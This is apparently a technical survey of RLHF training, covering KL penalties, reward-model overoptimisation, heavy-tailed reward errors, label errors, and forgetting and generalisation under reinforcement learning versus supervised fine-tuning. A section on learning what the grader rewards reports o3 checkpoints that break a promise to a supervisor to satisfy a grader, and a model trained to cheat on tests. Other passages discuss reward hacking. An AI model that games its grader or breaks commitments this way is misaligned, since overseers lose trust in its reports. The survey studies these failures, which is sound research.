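In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty, using a policy and a reward model with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller KL divergence, but at any given divergence the gold reward was the same for every penalty strength, including zero.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. This is expected, because the tilted target has the highest proxy reward of any policy at its divergence, and the penalty steers training towards it. But the gold reward at a given KL did not measurably rise, so the gap between the two scores grew. The researchers left the penalty out of their other runs for this reason.

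They warn that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and it comes from one combination of model sizes. PPO's clipping also slows the policy's movement, so even the runs without a penalty were somewhat restrained. Early stopping can prevent most of the damage if developers know where to stop, and a penalty holds the policy at roughly the chosen distance without anyone watching the run.

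KL is a poor measure of how far a policy has been optimised when comparing different methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its true reward peaked at a larger KL. Some changes to a policy, such as a harmless shift in phrasing, increase the KL without affecting the learned reward or the true reward, while a small, targeted change can affect both a lot. A KL limit that suits best-of-n may therefore be too low for PPO.

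### How large a budget do the labels support?

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. For M comparisons and a budget of K nats, they prove that the gain in gold reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the σ√(2K) bound. The second arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so even a perfect ranking of the relevant responses would not support a larger gain.

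Adding data therefore has diminishing returns. With p = 1, the second limit is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 nats for 300,000. Using 500 times as much data raises the highest possible gain by only 37%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama reward model as the gold standard. They trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The researchers applied best-of-n to these responses, with n up to 8,192, and also reweighted them by e^(r/β) to approximate the tilted target. They then recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved.

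A curve of the form constant + slope × √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. It explained about 95% to 96% when the labels followed Bradley–Terry probabilities, which reversed a third of them. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse, but log M fitted almost as well. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, log M explained 99.0% of the variation, compared with 99.2% for √(log M). The evidence for slow growth is therefore stronger than the evidence for the square root.

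The advice is to let the KL budget K grow in line with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify about 2.3 more nats. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so developers can't use the formula to calculate a starting value. They could instead find the best KL once, by having a held-out judge or people evaluate the outputs, and then adjust it as the dataset grows. They could keep a run near the chosen value with the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used to vary β.

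The theory also has gaps. It assumes that the quality of each response is independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others, whereas a real reward model generalises between similar responses. Its ideal proxy is never overconfident, so exceeding the budget would increase divergence without raising or lowering quality. The theory therefore explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. The experiments did not train a policy by reinforcement learning, and PPO and best-of-n use KL so differently that the best budget for PPO needs to be measured separately.

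### Heavy-tailed errors

The σ√(2K) bound relies on extreme scores being very rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that no such bound exists if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Some policies then achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model, while their true quality is no better than the reference model's.

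For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. The reference then produces errors above 1,000 once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference raises the average score by at least 10 points. Its KL from the reference is only 0.15 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point gain would need a KL of at least 50 nats.

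If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary text from a Llama chat model, the 7-billion-parameter model's scores were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences that this reward model would score extremely highly. The best one they found scored 2.2, against an average of 0.3. It was so unlikely under the Llama model that producing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by only about 0.02 points. They searched a tiny part of the possible text, but found no sign of the catastrophic case.

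The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training will find them. A training run of two million samples would probably never produce a response with a probability of one in a billion. Developers can remove the problem by capping the reward, but the capped reward will be too low where a very large one is deserved, as with a trading system's profits.

If real reward models are light-tailed, something else must cause the fall in gold rewards, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that the reward model's errors depend on quality. In their example, true quality has a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's error has a standard deviation of 2 for ordinary responses, which are within one point of average quality, and is zero for all others. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet a proxy score of 4 is about 150 times more likely to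 come from an ordinary response with a large positive error than from one whose true quality is 4. Strong optimisation therefore selects ordinary responses. Errors that depend on quality are a more plausible threat to current training than heavy tails, and a KL penalty only limits how far this selection goes.

### Staying close to a model that imitates people

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a policy can stay close to the reference, which developers trust because it imitates people, without staying close to people. Suppose that people never take some action and the reference gives it a probability of 1%. The reference is still a good model of people, with a forward KL of 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the reference exactly has a KL of zero from it but an infinite KL from people.

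Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an idealised imitator that assigns weight to every computable explanation of its data, halving the weight for each extra bit needed to describe the explanation. One explanation is that people behave as they have so far until some new kind of event occurs, and then follow a simple rule, such as maximising the reward. Past data cannot count against this explanation, because the event has not happened yet. If describing the event and the rule takes L extra bits, switching to the rule after the event adds at most about 0.69 × L nats to a policy's KL divergence from the imitator, however long the policy then follows the rule. More training data help very little, since simple new events keep occurring.

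To look for something similar in a real model, they had Mixtral, an open model trained only to predict text, continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. They used PPO to train the teacher to elicit positive replies from the student, as scored by a sentiment classifier. A fixed KL penalty either prevented learning or became negligible next to the reward, so they gave the teacher a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

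With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty message usually led to an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Establishing the silence used much of the budget, but continuing it added almost no KL divergence, because Mixtral also predicts that a silent conversation will stay silent. With 10 nats, the policy did the same less reliably. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

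A total KL limit of 10 nats allows a model to always do something that the reference model does only once in 22,000 episodes. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would answer a student with repeated silence. They also found that longer conversations did not weaken the effect when the total KL limit stayed fixed, so developers should monitor the total KL rather than the average per token.

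The experiment supports only part of the argument. Silence was a simple policy for the teacher, but nothing suggests that it was simple because it was optimal, which is the theorem's explanation. The reward also depended only on the student's replies, whereas a reward model trained on people's comparisons of the teacher's messages would presumably have penalised empty ones.

The proposed remedy is a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person gives it. If the true model is among the plausible ones, a policy's KL from this reference is at least as large as its KL from the person, so limiting KL from the reference also limits KL from the person. The reference's probabilities no longer add up to 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system has to ask a person for help. Nobody knows how to compute such a reference for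 a large language model, so the proposal remains theoretical.

### Fluent text with the wrong goal

A coding error in Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment showed a simpler limit of the penalty, which can keep text natural even when the reward is wrong. The error reversed the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so the policy was trained to produce the lowest-rated text while still keeping to natural language. It ended up writing only sexually explicit text.

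The penalty measures how likely a text is under the reference, not whether the text is good. The 10-nat target in the sentiment runs was loose enough for a policy to write only content that the reference rarely produces. The penalty can even make a wrong goal more harmful by keeping the output readable. Ziegler and colleagues instead proposed a safeguard that would have let any labeler halt the run, modelled on the cord that any Toyota worker can pull to stop the production line.

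### Stronger penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

One response to these problems is to charge more for large increases in a response's probability. The chi-squared divergence is the reference's average of (π/π_ref − 1)². Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, discuss a penalty that adds this to the KL divergence, which Huang and colleagues proposed in 2025. If w is the factor by which a response's probability changes, the optimal policy satisfies

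log w + 2w − 1 = (r − λ)/β

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the KL penalty alone, w grows exponentially with the reward. Here the 2w term dominates for large rewards, so w grows only in proportion to them.

In the A, B and C example at β = 1, suppose that the reward model wrongly gives C a score of 10 instead of 3:

| Penalty | Share of C at a score of 3 | Share of C at a score of 10 |
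|---|---|---|
| KL | 39% | 99.9% |
| KL plus chi-squared | 10% | 24% |

The error multiplies C's odds by about 1,100 with the KL penalty alone, but by only about 3 with the combined penalty. The combined penalty would also discourage exploitation in the heavy-tailed example, because raising a one-in-a-billion response to a probability of 1% produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000.

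The drawback is that the penalty discourages excellent responses that the reference model rarely gives, along with responses that exploit errors. According to Wu and colleagues, Huang's team showed that the penalty reduces overoptimisation. Wu and colleagues themselves prove that training with fresh comparisons learns efficiently under a broad family of penalties. Their proof assumes that the true reward is among a finite set of candidates, so it does not cover a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences.

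A second approach is to fit several reward models to the same comparisons and accept a high score only where the models agree. If three models score a strange response 9, 1 and 2, taking the minimum gives it a score of 1, whereas taking the average would give it 4. Ensembles cannot correct errors that all their members share. Aouad and colleagues list them among the methods that reduce overoptimisation, but they also cite a paper by Eisenstein and colleagues subtitled "Reward model ensembles mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

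Fresh labels address the cause more directly, because they train the reward model on the text that the policy now produces. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the current policy's outputs during their main summarisation runs, and retrained the reward model 19 times in each run. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries to those from a run with the same number of labels collected in advance, 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news. Fresh labels made no difference for the simpler style tasks. Each result comes from a single run, and runs varied a lot.

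Gao and colleagues' formula roughly estimates the possible benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gold reward rises by b × d × log k more than it would in a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. This estimate assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold for very many rounds.

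Continuous collection also made it harder for Ziegler's team to check the labelers' work, and the team did not notice in time that labelers were favouring copied sentences. They recommended collecting labels in batches between training runs. New labels can correct a reward model that mispredicts what people prefer, but they do not fix the problem when the labelers themselves are using the wrong standard.

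### What happens to label errors under supervised training?

SFT trains the policy to imitate a fixed set of human labels, so the policy has no score to exploit, but it does copy the labels' errors. If 5% of demonstrations contain an invented fact, a policy that fits them perfectly will produce invented facts in about 5% of its answers.

Training on rewards can reduce label errors or amplify them. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer and a confident wrong one equally often, and labelers prefer the wrong one 60% of the time. SFT on the winners of random pairs would give the wrong answer 55% of the time. The tilted target multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5 raised to the power 1/β, so at β = 0.1 it would give the wrong answer 98% of the time. If labelers instead prefer the correct answer 60% of the time, SFT would give the correct answer 55% of the time and the tilted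 target would give it 98% of the time.

Reward training with a weak penalty can therefore make the model almost always give the response that only a small majority of labelers prefer. This helps when labelers' mistakes are random but does harm when they share a bias. In either case, SFT on chosen responses roughly preserves the labelers' split. These are predictions from the formulas, and it would be useful to test how the two methods handle the same label errors.

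Other supervised losses are less safe than plain SFT. Best-of-n fine-tuning can still favour responses that its reward model scores too highly, though each round can make a response at most n times as likely. Aouad and colleagues cite 2024 work by Rafailov and colleagues that found the same rise and fall in quality with DPO.

### Learning what the grader rewards

So far, exploitation has meant finding particular responses that the reward model scores too highly. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training.

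Such a model is hard to detect because it behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants another, and trained a second copy with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Any difference in how the copies behaved would show whose preference the model follows.

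In one coding task, the model had to break an explicit promise to a supervisor in order to finish:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% broke the promise |
| Late in training | 87% broke the promise | 9% broke the promise |

The trend was similar for neutral choices of coding style. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions followed the grader more strongly over users, developers or an invented EU law. Their choices between the other parties changed comparatively little, so they had not simply become more responsive to the documents. In a separate test, training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

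The grader in these documents was an automatic checker of code, not a reward model fitted to human comparisons, and the results cover only coding tasks. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than on others. But the method gives better evidence than reading the model's reasoning, because it measures whether a belief about the grader changes what the model does.

A KL penalty gives little protection against a model learning to predict what its grader will reward. The penalty depends only on the probabilities of the model's outputs, so two policies that write the same responses during training receive the same penalty, even if one does what its developers want and the other does what it predicts the grader will reward. Fresh labels have the same weakness if they cover only situations in which the two policies behave the same way. Plain SFT on human responses doesn't reward the model for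 predicting a grader, but Højmark and colleagues did not test whether it avoids the problem.

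## Which method preserves more of what the model could already do?

Training a model on new tasks can make it lose abilities it already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This is separate from generalisation, which is whether a newly learned skill also works on tasks unlike the training ones. In most experiments, reinforcement learning causes much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The main reason seems to be that the model trains on its own current responses, rather than the KL penalty. The advantage of reinforcement learning in generalisation is less certain, because SFT has matched it when given suitable data and enough training. Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the responses, so only some of it carries over to rewards learned from human feedback.

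### The benchmark losses of InstructGPT

Reinforcement learning from a learned reward can weaken abilities a model already had. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage, and on a test of French-to-English translation. They called the loss an "alignment tax". GPT-3 had no training on human labels, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the supervised stage and how much from reinforcement learning.

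Their remedy was to mix the PPO updates with updates that raise the log-probability of text from GPT-3's original training data. The objective becomes

J(π) + γ × average log π(text), over the original training text

where γ sets the weight of the added term. This greatly reduced the losses without lowering labelers' preference for the model. Raising β alone worked less well: it cut the reward considerably and never fully restored the scores on SQuAD and DROP.

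A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. InstructGPT's prompts were far less varied than its original training text. They came from customers, who mostly wanted open-ended writing, so the penalty did not directly measure changes in how the model translated French or answered questions about a passage.

Replay means mixing old material into training. In the two-behaviour model of Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, replay changes the optimal policy only under SFT. With their reverse-KL objective, it only ensures that every small batch includes old behaviour, which might otherwise be missing by chance.

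### How large is the gap?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained Llama and Qwen models on one task at a time: following precise instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic. They then measured the average loss of accuracy on the other tasks, on mathematics and on two safety tests. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, while GRPO gave a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The changes are in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement:

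| Model and training task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

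In three of the six cases GRPO also gained more on the training task, so it did not forget less simply by learning less.

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen vision-language model on seven question-answering datasets in sequence. By the end, accuracy had fallen from its best level on each dataset by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, went from 47.5% to 30.6% with SFT and to 48.3% with GRPO. SFT on all seven datasets at once also lowered the score, to 33.2%, so training in sequence did not cause the drop. In a smaller test, average forgetting was 4.4 points with SFT, 2.8 points when replay made up a quarter of the SFT data, and 0.4 points with GRPO.

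Lai and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for SFT than for GRPO, which may account for some of the gap. Not every reinforcement learning algorithm preserved the model's existing abilities. ReMax, which compares each response with the model's most probable one, lowered the MMLU-Pro score to 35.4%. GRPO also improved the model much less than SFT did where the model began with little skill. On questions about pathology images, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 41.3% with GRPO and to 62.2% with SFT.

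### Distance from the starting model

To deal with the learning-rate problem, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method, at overlapping ranges of learning rates, and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. They trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. The reinforcement learning used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They used six unrelated benchmarks to measure how much of its earlier ability the model had kept.

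With reinforcement learning, scores on tasks the model could already do stayed nearly flat as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gains on the new task came with substantial forgetting, most sharply in mathematics. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern when tested on opening and closing drawers. With SFT on the chemistry task, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters faced much the same trade-off as the smaller one.

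They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best was

KL(π_ref ‖ π), averaged over prompts from the new task

A quadratic function of this quantity explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a toy image task. Developers can track the quantity during training because measuring it requires no data from the old tasks.

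In the toy task, a small network classifies a handwritten digit as even or odd by outputting any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. The network had also learned to recognise clothing, and forgetting meant losing accuracy on that. Every correct answer was equally common in its initial training, so an ideal starting network would give each one a probability of 20%. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. A policy that fits these labels is log 5, or 1.61 nats, from the ideal starting network in reverse KL. Another dataset used two labels for each parity, and a policy that fits it is 0.92 nats away. A reward for any correct answer does not require the policy to move away from the ideal starting network. The two datasets gave different trade-offs, but forgetting followed the same curve in both as a function of KL(π_ref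 ‖ π).

If forgetting depends on how far the policy moves from the starting network, SFT should forget little when its labels keep the policy close. To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues built an "oracle" dataset from the starting network's distribution with the wrong answers removed, which is the nearest fully accurate distribution. SFT on the oracle labels forgot less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting.

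The oracle result covers only the toy task, and an experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that it may not carry over easily. They also tried SFT on the starting model's own correct answers. In principle those answers come from the oracle distribution, but for a similar gain this training caused much more forgetting than GRPO. This may be because a limited sample of answers represents the distribution poorly, and training at a high learning rate then fits those particular answers. A lower rate reduced the forgetting, but the model did not reach the same accuracy even with five times as many passes over the data. They also report that the link between KL and forgetting did not always hold in their experiments.

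### The penalty measures the opposite direction

Shenfeld's predictor of forgetting is KL(π_ref ‖ π), whereas the usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref), which increases only slightly when the policy stops giving answers that the reference model gave.

If the digit network gives one of the five correct answers 99.6% of the time and each of the others 0.1%, KL(π ‖ π_ref) is 1.58 nats and KL(π_ref ‖ π) is 3.92 nats. As the other four answers become rarer, the first cannot exceed 1.61 nats, but the second can grow without limit. A small KL(π ‖ π_ref) penalty therefore does not guarantee a small KL(π_ref ‖ π), the quantity that best predicted forgetting.

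In the toy experiment, the direction of the KL divergence made little difference, since KL(π ‖ π_ref) still explained 93% of the variation. Measures of how far the network's parameters had moved explained only 34% to 58%, and changes in its internal activations 52% to 55%. All these figures are correlations. Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know how a large shift on a new task disrupts old knowledge.

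### Why does reinforcement learning forget less?

The two methods differ in several ways at once, and each difference has been proposed as the cause.

Models in Shenfeld's runs forgot little even though they were trained without a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with a penalty weight of β = 0.05 and with no penalty (β = 0), and found similar trade-offs except in instruction-tuned Llama models. When Lai and colleagues removed the penalty, average accuracy over their seven datasets was 59.5%, compared with 60.0% with it. But training became unstable on the last three datasets, and they had to restart it from earlier checkpoints several times. The model also began to describe things that weren't there. On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in a picture, it scored 74.2% when it reasoned before answering, compared with 88.5% for the model trained with the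 penalty. When answering directly, the model trained without the penalty did slightly better.

So most of the advantage doesn't depend on the penalty, though the penalty may protect abilities that the training tasks don't use. A KL term can also greatly reduce forgetting in SFT, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with new facts. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) got a more modest result in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They kept the policy close to its starting model to preserve its ability to follow instructions, which improved on plain SFT but somewhat reduced accuracy on the training task.

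Reinforcement learning lowers the probability of wrong answers, which plain SFT does not do directly. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a loss that contrasts correct answers with wrong ones written by another model. Training with SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, while their reinforcement learning runs that ignored wrong answers caused less.

Chen's results with REINFORCE are consistent with this. REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm that gives wrong answers no weight when the reward is 0 or 1. The Llama model trained with it on the game Countdown lost nothing on other tasks, but gained only 7.5 points on Countdown, compared with 60.4 with GRPO. Comparing good answers with bad ones therefore helped the model learn but was not needed to prevent forgetting.

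Lai and colleagues attribute GRPO's low forgetting to the lack of a learning signal from reward when every response to a prompt earns the same score. SFT keeps training the model towards the given answer even if the model has mastered the prompt or has no chance of solving it. This difference probably contributes, but two results suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. REINFORCE also forgot little, although it continues to reinforce correct answers to prompts the model has mastered. When Lai's team removed the prompts that the model never solved, average forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

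The best-supported explanation for why RL causes less forgetting is that the model trains on its own recent responses, known as on-policy data. Chen and colleagues tested how recent the responses must be by running SFT on the model's correct answers and generating new answers at the start of each pass over the data. With two Qwen models, this matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT and caused little or no forgetting. Developers can therefore get much of the benefit with a supervised loss, without generating new responses at every step.

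Existing theory only partly explains why reinforcement learning forgets little. In Chen's simulations, reverse KL forgot more than forward KL when the policy could represent only one cluster of outputs. People often expect this result, because reverse KL can abandon part of a distribution. To reach the same overlap with a new cluster, forward KL lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and reverse KL lost 0.70. When the policy could represent two clusters, forward KL lost 0.12 and reverse KL almost nothing. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove a version of this second result, in which the disturbance to the old behaviour shrinks exponentially as the old and new behaviours become more distinct. Their proof uses a target that includes the old behaviour. Runs with β = 0 have no such target, so the proof does not explain why they also forget little.

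### Correct answers in the wrong style

SFT can cause errors even if every label is correct. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* for a simple classifier that can express each answer in several ways, just as "4" and "four" both answer 2 + 2. If the teacher always writes "four", SFT trains the model to write "four" too, whereas a reward for correctness is the same for both.

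The preference does harm because the classifier uses the same weights for style and meaning. Suppose it gives its two ways of saying yes a score of 1.0 each and its two ways of saying no, "no" and "incorrect", 0.6 each. It outputs the highest-scoring answer, which is yes, and this is correct. Now suppose that training it to imitate a teacher on other inputs has raised the score of "no" by 0.5 and lowered that of "incorrect" by 0.5. The average score for a negative answer is still 0.6, but "no" now scores 1.1, so the classifier wrongly outputs "no".

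Liang and colleagues prove that, for a limited span of training on a new task, supervised fine-tuning causes errors on the old task while reinforcement learning causes none. Both methods start from a classifier with perfect accuracy and no preference of style. The proof assumes that the new task's teacher prefers one expression more strongly for one answer than for the other, and that the new prompts don't average to zero. It also assumes exact average gradients and a reward that judges correctness perfectly. The result identifies one possible cause of forgetting but doesn't show how much of the forgetting in language models comes from it.

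### What carries over to a learned reward?

Training on the policy's own responses should help preserve existing abilities regardless of where the reward comes from, because it limits each update to responses the model already produces. Two of the other protections are weaker.

First, a learned reward depends partly on style. Reward models often favour longer answers, for example, so reinforcement learning can also push the policy towards a style unrelated to correctness, in which case Liang's guarantee would not apply.

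Second, a reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so GRPO would almost never stop updating the policy. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation within each group, so in a group of two, scores of 2.01 and 2.00 become advantages of 1 and −1, the same as for a correct and an incorrect answer. The policy therefore keeps changing on prompts where the difference in score may be noise.

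The SFT data in these experiments came mostly from other models, which makes it more like human demonstrations than like the chosen responses in human comparisons. Those chosen responses often come from an earlier copy of the policy, so SFT on them may cause less forgetting. None of these experiments measured forgetting after training both ways on the same human comparisons. It is reasonable to expect reinforcement learning to preserve more than SFT on demonstrations, but it may still lose some abilities, as it did with InstructGPT.

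### Does supervised training only memorise?

A model may keep its old abilities and still fail to apply a new skill outside the training tasks. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compared how well the two methods avoid this failure. In one task, a model combines four playing cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Models trained with reinforcement learning adapted to changed rules and unfamiliar images, while models trained with SFT tended to keep applying the rules from training. The model still needed SFT first, to make its output format stable enough for reinforcement learning to work.

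Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, tracked accuracy on the same card game throughout training and found that the comparison depended on when SFT stopped. During SFT, accuracy under the new rules rose early and then declined, while accuracy under the training rules kept improving. Reinforcement learning then recovered much of the loss but generally did not exceed the early peak. In a broader test, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 55.3% on unfamiliar benchmarks at its peak, 51.1% at the end of SFT and 54.6% after reinforcement learning.

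The peak somewhat overstates SFT's performance, because the researchers used the test scores themselves to find it. The ordinary training and test losses did not show that the model had passed it. In the card game, reinforcement learning helped only when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems, because PPO needs a mixture of successes and failures to learn from.

Lin and colleagues studied why SFT failed under changed instructions, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The model learned to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", and was then told to answer with the numbers 1 to 4 instead. Its success rate usually fell to near zero. But when the researchers gave it the new instructions and still accepted the old words, it did almost as well as before. It could still solve the puzzle but was ignoring the instruction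 about how to answer, which had never varied in training.

Replacing the four commands with random words in each training example largely fixed this. A separate change, adding written-out reasoning to the examples, helped the model handle harder puzzles with larger grids and more boxes. SFT with both changes matched or beat reinforcement learning on these two games.

Length of training matters as well. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass over the data, it had improved in mathematics but gained little elsewhere, and on some tests it got worse. With more training, several other scores fell further and then recovered. After eight passes, they were above the starting model's:

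| Test | Before | After eight passes |
|---|---|---|
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 55.1% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 44.1% | 63.3% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8% | 74.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 68.9% |

Repeating a smaller set of problems led to a higher science test score than training once on a larger set. With the same number of training steps and batch size, eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9%, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000.

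The gains depended on good data and a capable model. Training on lower-quality solutions reduced the programming score to 20.4%, and weaker models copied the length of the worked solutions without improving much. The trained models also became less safe. Their reasoning sometimes justified answering harmful requests, for instance by treating the answer as educational. These experiments did not include a reinforcement learning run, so they show that SFT can generalise but don't establish which method generalises better. The results are also in tension with Jin's finding that longer SFT does harm. The data and schedules differ, so the safest course is to test on unfamiliar tasks throughout training.

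Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, made the most direct comparison. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. It had used eight responses per prompt, whereas SFT usually gets one, so they increased the SFT data in stages:

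| What the SFT data matched | Examples | General reasoning compared with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | About 15,000 | Worse |
| Number of correct responses | About 39,000 | Slightly worse |
| Number of all responses | About 138,000 | Comparable |
| All responses, from a mixture of two models | About 138,000 | Better |

The two largest datasets included about 98,000 responses with wrong final answers, which may have been useful because some of their intermediate steps were sound. Larger datasets also covered more of the rarely used problem-solving methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often in other subjects. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap to data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples used to train models that read images.

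Some of the difference in Hou's tests probably comes from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, the model scored 1.1% after SFT on about 15,000 answers from a larger model, and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. Most questions on that test have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected format, in which case the score is a poor measure of how well it reasoned.

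The best mixture took 90% of its responses from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, and Lin's worked reasoning also came from such a model. These results therefore show that SFT can pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, given enough examples, but not that developers could have skipped reinforcement learning.

Evidence on generalisation from human preferences is much more limited. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, reward training generalised from Reddit posts to news articles better than supervised training did, but it also used more human labels. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT could answer questions about code and sometimes follow instructions in other languages, though both were rare in its training data. They found this by trying out prompts and comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3, so it does not show whether the supervised stage alone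 would have been enough.

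## Does the tuned model lose variety, and does the penalty protect it?

Reinforcement learning from a learned reward usually makes a model's responses to the same prompt more alike than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does. The KL penalty protects variety only weakly, because even the policy that maximises the penalised reward can produce little variety at common penalty strengths (β), and training often fails to reach that policy. Someone who asks a factual question may not mind, since one good answer is enough, but a novelist looking for plots or a developer generating training data needs varied answers.

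### Measuring variety

A model has little variety within a prompt if it summarises the same post 16 times in nearly the same way, and it lacks variety across prompts if it gives every summary the same style, whatever the post.

Wording and meaning can also vary separately. "The meeting is on" and "The meeting is off" share most of their words but contradict each other. Researchers measure variety in wording by counting the different short word sequences (n-grams) in a set of responses and correcting for length. They measure variety in meaning with a network such as Sentence-BERT, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Variety is then 1 minus the average similarity. Another method uses a model that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

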